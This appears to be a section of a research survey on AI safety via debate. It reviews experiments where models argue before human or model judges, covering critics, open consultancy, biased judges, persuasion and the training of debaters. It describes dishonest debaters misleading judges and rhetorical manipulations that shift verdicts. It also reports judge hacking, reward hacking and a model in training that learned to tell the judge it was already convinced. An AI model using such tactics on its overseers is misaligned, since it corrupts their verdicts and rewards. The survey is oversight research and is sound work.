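Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, so the debates evidently did not need to be open-ended. Their model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse with more rounds. Judges in the 2024 training study were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Questions from the judge do not explain the change either, since human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

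The debaters' skill probably explains part of the difference in results. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the later team had essentially made models good enough at debating for results to appear. When Khan and colleagues tried weaker debaters, based on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, human judges were less accurate. The selection of drafts was probably not decisive, because accuracy in debates was at least 86% in every trial with GPT-4 models, including an early one without any selection, compared with 78% for Michael and colleagues. Differences in the instructions, the questions or the judges may account for the rest. Lack of skill is a weak explanation for the failures of 2022, when the writers were competent people.

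Verified quotations alone cannot explain the change, because the quotations in 2022 were also genuine. But Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately when it saw the arguments without the quotations, since a liar could make things up. It was much more accurate with only the quotations than with both.

This result agrees with Parrish and colleagues, who also found that adding arguments to quotations did not help judges. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 appear to contradict those of 2022 partly because they compared debate with different alternatives. Michael and colleagues compared it with a single adviser, and Khan and colleagues also compared it with no help. Neither team tested human judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so people might still benefit from the arguments even though GPT-4-Turbo did not.

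The judge's access to the story is the most convincing remaining explanation. In 2022, judges could check a quotation in context or search for a missing detail, and they were right about two thirds of the time with the story alone, so they needed the debaters less and could ignore them. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared both situations directly, using models as judges. On questions about a hidden article, debate was better than answering without the article, but not than answering with it. The number of turns again made little difference.

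### Finding evidence or judging arguments

If debate helps because the judge cannot see the story, the debaters may be doing little more than finding the right passage. Some evidence supports this objection. Readers told Pang and colleagues that about 19% of the hard questions in QuALITY needed only a sentence or two of context, and that another 55% needed a long paragraph or two. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that read long documents, reports that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

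In consultancy, human advisers revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), but their judges were less accurate, so the amount of evidence does not explain the difference in accuracy. Part of the explanation is that a dishonest adviser can quote at length and leave out the one line that would settle the question, and the judge cannot tell whether such a line exists. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote it. Khan and colleagues found that judges' failure to extract key evidence contributed to 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, while the honest side's poor choice of evidence contributed to 67% of those in debate.

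An opponent can also help the judge assess claims that no quotation can prove, such as the claim that a story never mentions bounty hunters. If the opponent cannproduce a line about them, the judge has some reason to believe there is none. Michael and colleagues think debaters needed fewer quotations than advisers did because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, but they did not test this separately.

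These replies show that opposition helps bring out evidence that one side would prefer to hide, but not that it helps a judge follow difficult reasoning. None of the experiments included a neutral assistant who looked for relevant passages without defending either answer, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on having opponents. A neutral assistant would be hard to use for oversight, though, because the supervisor would have to trust it to be neutral.

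Even if debate only helps the judge find evidence, it could be valuable when the source is too large for the judge to read, such as a body of scientific papers. It would still need something like the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues warn that without one, the dishonest side could invent a consistent alternative story that the judge cannot disprove. They also found little or no benefit from debate on questions without a hidden text.

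## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem, 2024 to 2026

In these debates, the judge can see the whole problem but reasons less well than the debaters. This is closer to what supervisors of capable AI systems will often face than a debate about a text the judge can't see. For example, engineers can read every line of a program that a model wrote and still be unable to tell whether it works. These questions are also a harder test for debate, because the judge can try to answer them without hearing a debate, which raises the score that debate has to beat.

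### Nine tests and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debate 128 questions from each of nine tests. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). Three tests involved an article that the judge could not see, and one used questions about images. The other five had text questions that the judge could read in full, on arithmetic, logic, common misconceptions, academic subjects and graduate-level science.

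Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tests. On the five tests that the judge could read in full, GPT-3.5 did only somewhat better after a debate than when answering alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

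The researchers read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often failing to recognize that the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In six of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer.

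The judges' training may explain part of this, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions rather than judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge. Telling the judges to reason step by step made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The judges were also all models, and Carro and colleagues later found that debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help weaker models.

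### Letting the adviser choose its answer

A person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, except that the chatbot chooses its own answer. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, therefore proposed using open consultancy as the baseline for debate. Training the adviser takes three steps:

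1. The adviser picks an answer.
2. It argues for that answer.
3. The more convinced the judge is, the higher the adviser's reward.

After training, people use the answer the adviser picks. Suppose the judge would find the best argument for the true answer 60% convincing and the best argument for the false answer 55% convincing. An adviser that can predict this gets more reward for defending the true answer, even if it would rather mislead people. It can be expected to pick the true answer every time, although the judge finds the two arguments almost equally convincing. If the false answer has the more convincing argument, the adviser can be expected to pick the false answer every time.

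Roger argues that open consultancy could even beat debate when the judge is erratic. If the judge's random errors are much larger than the five-point difference, the verdict in a debate is little better than chance. But in open consultancy, an adviser who cannot predict those errors still does best by telling the truth.

This comparison assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge also sees the opposing one. Akbir Khan, who had led the 2024 experiments with persuasive debaters, objected that debate works because the judge compares arguments. Someone could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is a fraction or that it is not, and a judge might accept either argument alone but would have to choose after seeing both. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable models. Another researcher, who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments,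 replied that models trained by debate would also choose their own answers, so the fair comparison would be between open consultancy and open debate, in which one side picks its answer and an opponent argues against it.

Kenton and colleagues made this comparison with models they had not trained for either role. They took the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave on its own as its choice, which was right for 84% of the questions on the five tests where the judge saw the whole problem. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the choice whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones, so overall accuracy was no higher.

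A user who only wants correct answers would gain nothing from the opponent in this experiment, but a developer who wants to avoid rewarding errors might still want one. Roger drew a similar distinction in a comment on the results of Kenton and colleagues, describing open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes rather than to catch its mistakes.

### More capable judges and debaters

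Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how results change as models become more capable. They measured each model's general ability using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's choices between models' answers. They also gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater.

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but they were no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer. The same model argued both sides, so any extra skill helped the honest side as well as the dishonest one. Results were similar on logic puzzles and the QuALITY stories. On questions about short encyclopedia articles, a model's ability made little difference to how well it judged or misled a judge.

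From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model were 400 points more capable than its supervisor. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, compared with between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, one of which involved finding flaws deliberately hidden in programs. This comparison greatly overstates how well debate works, because a judge who guesses is right half the time in a debate, whereas guessing almost never wins the other games. The estimate implies that the judge would learn almost nothing from the debate at this gap.

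### A critic who is free to agree

The clearest gains when the judge sees the whole problem come from experiments that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026. In their proposer-critic debates, the critic is another copy of the proposer's model and may agree with the proposer's answer. Neither has to defend a position it believes is false. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model accepts or rejects the answer. The baseline is open consultancy with the same answer.

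The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, which have hidden tests that determine whether a program works. They also used 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so accuracy would again favour a judge who accepts everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. The calculation starts with a separate F1 score for each label:

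F1 = 2 × answers the judge rightly gave the label / (answers the judge gave the label + answers that deserve it).

Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. In this invented example, two judges each evaluate 100 answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong.

| | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 70 of 70 | 50 of 70 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
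| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for correct answers | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The judges are equally accurate, but their macro-F1 scores are far apart.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, in which the stronger model acted as proposer and critic and the weaker one as judge. In the table below, the gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and open consultancy, in hundredths. The last two columns give the share of all answers that were wrong but that the judge accepted.

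| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Wrongly accepted, consultancy | Wrongly accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
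| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped the Claude, Gemini and larger Qwen judges and made no measurable difference for the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones.

In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program was supposed to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, that matched a requested total. To get the total, one counts each point together with all the points below it, then adds up these counts. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5 (3 + 1 + 1), but the program did not reject smaller requests. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic explained that the program's lower limit was wrong. The judge then worked through a new three-point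 example, saw the program fail and rejected it.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The critics had a clear advantage over the judge in the three successful pairings and were about as good as the judge in the other two. Models found it easier to check an answer than to produce one in all five pairings, so this alone was not enough for a pairing to succeed.

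To see whether judges did their own checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts of correct verdicts. It found independent checking in at least 88% of the transcripts from the successful pairings, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted it with 99% confidence.

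The successful judges ended up with almost the same macro-F1 as their critics, which could also happen if they had copied the critics' verdicts. Judges who did that would be easy to mislead if the critic had learned to win by inventing faults, so evidence on whether the judges checked the critics' claims is important. However, that evidence comes from one model's reading of the transcripts, without a comparison with human readers.

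The researchers stress that the explanation also rests on only five pairings. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. A developer could test both conditions before relying on debate, but only on questions with known answers, and would have to assume that the result carries over to questions nobody can check.

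Further runs with the larger Qwen debaters support the idea that the critic needs an advantage. When the researchers replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters, the gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The judge's score after a debate barely changed, but its score after consultancy rose sharply, so the critic had less to add.

The results also depended on the judge's instructions, which originally told it to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. With simpler instructions that left this out, the smaller Qwen judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate for that pairing. The original instructions had sometimes led this judge to invent faults in working programs. However, the gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler instructions.

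Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the answer and this message did as well as those who saw the full debate, and in the successful pairings the two formats led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A second adviser who wrote and defended a separate answer was not an effective substitute for the critic. On programming problems, adding this adviser made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made Qwen3-4B a worse judge. If the goal is only to label answers, a single independent critique works about as well as a full debate and takes less computation. The experiment did not test whether rebuttals are useful when models train on the verdicts.

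In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges accepted 90% of faulty answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers blame the answer key. They afterwards found flaws in 57% of the problems, such as tests that contradicted the instructions, so a judge could be right about a program and still be marked wrong. They chose the problems for the later experiment partly because the answer keys were more reliable.

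### Asking the models to resolve their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models cooperate instead of compete. Two models that disagree about a question try to find the specific point on which their disagreement depends. After reading each other's arguments, each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They continue for up to five turns, and then a weaker model gives the final answer.

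The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Judges' accuracy averaged 19.6% on their own, 49.2% after a debate in which neither side could change its answer, 57.0% after reading independent arguments from both models, and 62.1% after the cooperative discussion. Picking between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, so the debates gave these judges no useful information about which side was right.

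The 62.1% score for cooperation mostly measures how often the models settled on the right answer, rather than how well the judge chose. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it adopted their shared answer in all but 2 of 607 cases. Always choosing the more accurate model in each pair would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%. Cooperation's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges and disappeared with stronger ones.

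Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth. They warn of "agreement traps", in which the models settle on the same wrong answer and leave the judge no disagreement to investigate. Their method therefore cannot replace opposed rewards when the models may be dishonest.

### Unequal advocates in legal cases

The debaters in most of these experiments are copies of one model, so neither side is generally more skilful. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the advocates differ in skill. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models of varying quality wrote arguments for both sides (Law Society of Ireland, *Judge Dread?*), and other models read the facts and a selection of these arguments before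 deciding.

Across 20 model configurations, the stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study*. In some match-ups they won more than 90%.

These figures show that a model's verdict can depend heavily on who argues each side. They do not measure error, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases without an agreed right answer, and a good judge would sometimes be swayed by a better argument. On an easier question, the facts might outweigh a difference in the debaters' skill. Having copies of the same model argue both sides reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a model may still be better at defending one answer for reasons unrelated to which is true.

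## Human judges with prior beliefs and biases, 2025 and 2026

People who judged debates about stories hidden from them had no opinion about the answer beforehand. Supervisors often will have one, and Irving and colleagues wrote that one of the main ways debate could fail is that judges believe what they want to hear. The 1972 mock trial suggested that hearing two speakers can weaken a prior expectation, but its case was invented and had no correct verdict. Since 2025, researchers have used questions with known answers and asked judges for their opinions before the debate.

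### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The researchers took claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. A typical claim is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

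Each judge first said whether they thought a claim was true and how sure they were. They then questioned either the two sides in a debate or the adviser in a consultancy. GPT-4o played both debaters and the adviser. After three rounds, the judge answered again. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
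| Mainstream | 63.4%, 55.9% | 64.2%, 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3%, 64.3% | 62.0%, 69.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, but these figures are debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy. The lead is larger among mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics the lead is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the two groups.

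The sceptics were also initially almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general attitude to COVID-19 is a poor guide to whether they were wrong on a particular claim. The experiment is therefore only a weak test of whether debate can correct a false belief.

### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues wrote specific questions that people would tend to answer incorrectly if they held a false general belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people have not followed, such as quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten questions about each.

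Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half in each condition chose the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In this example, one statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The other said that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

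Next, they read a debate on the specific question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote at most 100 words per turn for three rounds. For example, one debater might mention that Concorde carried passengers, while the other argued that nobody could ban something that did not work. The participants then answered the specific question again. Another group questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate. Each person took part in only one session, and the study covers 507 human decisions.

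| General belief at the start | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60.4%, 58.3% | 61.7%, 70.2% |
| False | 37.5%, 34.4% | 20.0%, 44.4% |
| All | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |

The overall gain from debate has a p-value of 0.028, so a gain this large would be unlikely if debate made no difference. The gains for the two belief groups are not significant separately. People with a false general belief improved most, but they were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

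The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final score is not clearly better than guessing, since 92 people who guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time. But guessing cannot explain the improvement. If people had answered at random after the debate, about half of the 38 who started out right would have switched to the wrong answer, but only 4 did.

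Two more groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105. Neither change is significant by itself. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, so 10 points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16.

### Correcting errors and keeping right answers

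The percentages in both papers make it possible to work out how many judges changed their answers in each direction.

| Experiment | Format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
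| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did better than a single adviser because far fewer judges gave up correct answers. It did not correct a larger share of wrong answers.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who heard a single adviser argue against their answer switched 75% of the time when their answer was wrong and 51% of the time when it was right. Judges who heard both sides switched less often in both cases, and were especially unlikely to give up a right answer.

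This matters for training because a judge who abandons a right answer rewards a model for deceiving them. It is still a smaller benefit than correcting false beliefs. Neither experiment included people who answered twice without reading the models' arguments, so some of the switches may come from reconsidering the question rather than from anything the models wrote.

Consultancy also made people overconfident. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would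 have scored by always answering 50%.

Judges' confidence after a debate is some guide to their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from about 61% to 75%. A developer could train on confident verdicts alone, but in this sample that would have excluded almost three quarters of the verdicts.

### Does the correction carry over to related questions?

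A person who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on other questions about them. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same development. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% on the one they answered after it.

The data do not establish the paper's claim that this benefit transfers. Because the two questions differed, the researchers compared the final score with guessing, and the p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, was 1.0. They also point out that the score was close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the question they had read about. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, too wide to show that the two groups did equally well.

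### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues report more mixed results for models than their paper's title suggests. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not quite significantly. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain than people did. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers wrote a false general belief into the model's instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. With a true belief in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%.

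Instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a person's actual belief. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have given more weight to the first part of that instruction than to the second. Rahman and colleagues also assigned beliefs and personal backgrounds to copies of GPT-4o, and these judges were right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people. The difference between people and models therefore seems to depend on the model, the questions and the instructions, and may not reflect a general weakness of AI judges.

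### Persuasion without an opponent

Judges may give up right answers after consultancy partly because AI models have become very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 19,000 text conversations in which a person or a model tried to change someone's mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

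The participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who talked to an elite debater moved 8.3 points further towards the debater's position than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and a model increased it by about 21 pence.

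The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. But among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

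These results show why a single adviser is dangerous, but they don't show that debate would fail, because nobody in these conversations was there to point out false claims. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent has a reason to point them out, and Carro and colleagues found that far fewer people abandoned right answers when they heard an opponent. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so a change of opinion was not necessarily a mistake.

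The findings support limits on length. If each side can make dozens of claims per turn, the opponent may not have room to answer them all, and the judge will not have time to check them. Most debate experiments already limit both sides to the same short length, which removes the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues identified.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

One debater may win through style even with an opponent present. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had found suspicious. Each side described the case, argued for its accusation, and then rebutted the other side. The judges had not read the story.

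The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring** gives extra weight to information that the judge saw early on.
- **Verbosity** makes the case longer.
- **Fallacies** add faulty reasoning, such as treating two options as the only ones.
- **Jargon** replaces plain words with technical or legal language.

They applied each method to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the other side in others. There were 68 debates, including four unaltered ones for comparison, and 369 people each judged one.

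Verdicts shifted an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges were otherwise evenly divided, the manipulated side would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four individual methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment shows an effect only for the methods combined.

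Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on six model judges. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on a model, and ordinary uses of jargon or long speeches may have less effect. This selection resembles training, in which a debater would also repeat whatever worked. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, saw a model learn during training to write that the judge was already convinced.

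A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the other side's rebuttals still addressed the original arguments and not the fallacies added in the rewrite. The experiment therefore left out the main safeguard that debate is meant to provide.

The verbosity condition also gave the manipulated side an additional supporting reason, so judges who preferred that side may have responded to the content as well as the length. The study had no consultancy condition, so it cannot show whether debate is more vulnerable to rhetoric than other ways of supervising a model. It also did not test whether the effects would cancel out if both sides used these methods.

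The data support the claim that selected changes in how one side argues can shift human verdicts when the other side does not adapt. This is narrower than the title's claim that cognitive biases compromise debate, but it is still a problem for a developer who uses those verdicts as rewards. Verdicts shifted towards the side whose arguments were changed, whether it was right or wrong, so some of the reward would go to style.

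The judges were not very accurate. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

Some judges resisted the manipulation. The 88 people who later identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them, but they were asked about it after their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected. Among judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that directs them to the evidence,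 but they have not yet tested this.

### Whether a jury can correct a judge's errors

Selecting better judges or giving them checklists may not remove errors that many people share. In a 2026 paper on judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report. The paper concerns recursive protocols, in which the debaters keep dividing a disputed claim.

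A majority vote can cancel out random errors, but not errors that most judges share. If people reliably misjudge a certain kind of claim, a dishonest debater can build an argument that depends on such a claim and steer the debate towards it.

Voudouris and colleagues propose juries whose members have different weaknesses. In an invented example, three judges each misjudge 100 of 1,000 claims. Their majority verdict is wrong on 100 claims if they all misjudge the same ones, but on only about 28 if their errors are independent. A dishonest debater could still aim for those 28. Voudouris and colleagues therefore emphasise the worst claim a debater can reach, which a jury with good average accuracy may still get wrong.

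Carro and colleagues tested parts of this idea. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of only two groups after the debate. Both methods show a significant increase after the debate, but this mainly reflects the benefit of the debate, since the voting rule was the same before and after. A better test of voting is to compare the groups with individuals, who were right 59% of the time after a debate. The confidence-weighted vote did about six points better, which could easily be luck with 72 groups.

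Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose. In the earlier experiments on logic puzzles, a group member who had the answer could often show the others that it was correct, but these groups could not look up the facts in question, such as the history of supersonic flight.

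The researchers tested diversity only with model judges. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Among the copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% compared with 8.6%), while in the mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8% compared with 11.1%). Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and adding more judges made no significant difference to any type of panel.

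These results fit the prediction that a jury of similar judges will keep its shared errors, but they are weaker evidence that diversity solves the problem. The mixed panels varied both the judges' models and their assigned personal backgrounds, so either could explain the improvement. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, although independent votes are the simplest way for different weaknesses to cancel out. Their debaters also defended fixed statements and were not trained against the jury, so they could not search for claims that most of its members would misjudge.

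## Training models by debate, 2023 to 2026

Most experiments so far have used existing models as debaters, without training them further. The 2018 proposal was to train models by debate, which demands much more of the judge because a model in training learns to do more of whatever the judge rewards, including what the judge rewards by mistake.

In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and a model solves 60% of its problems. The judge's verdicts are right 86% of the time, and the model's average reward is 0.62. If the model learned to solve every problem, its reward would rise to 0.90. But the judge accepts 95% of solutions that mention an impressive theorem, whether right or wrong. The untrained model rarely mentions one, so a test before training would hardly reveal the problem. In training, the model can raise its average reward to 0.95 by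 mentioning a theorem every time, without solving any more problems. The judge's verdicts are then right only 59% of the time.

A critic could tell the judge that the theorem is irrelevant. But the critic trains on the same judge's verdicts, so it may instead learn to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

### Early attempts with hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of the language model Claude 2 to debate questions about the QuALITY stories. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's and received a higher reward the more the judge favored its answer. The judge, which could not see the story, was also trained, using the answer key. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters became better at winning,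 but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The improvement seems to have come from training the judge, which requires questions with known answers.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained only the debaters against a fixed judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that had learned from human verdicts, and the debater was a much smaller Llama 3 model. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers continued the debate from each to see how confident the judge ended up in the debater's answer. The two confidences, r₁ and r₂, determined how strongly the model should learn to prefer the first version:

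P(prefer version 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If one speech leaves the judge 60% confident and the other 50%, the model learns to prefer the first with a probability of about 67%.

The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated earlier transcripts. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the debaters were trained without the answer key. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the advisers repeated themselves more. The advisers' gains also carried over less well to a different judge, probably because the advisers had learned to exploit quirks of the first one.

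Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the debaters' rebuttals mattered. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading speeches by two opposed advisers who had not seen each other's arguments, and 68% with one adviser.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the models' instructions without changing the models themselves. They began with 35 debating strategies, including rational argument, emotional appeals and deception. After each tournament, they generally dropped the less successful half and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment selected strategies that persuaded the judge, and another selected pairs of strategies that helped the judge find the right answer.

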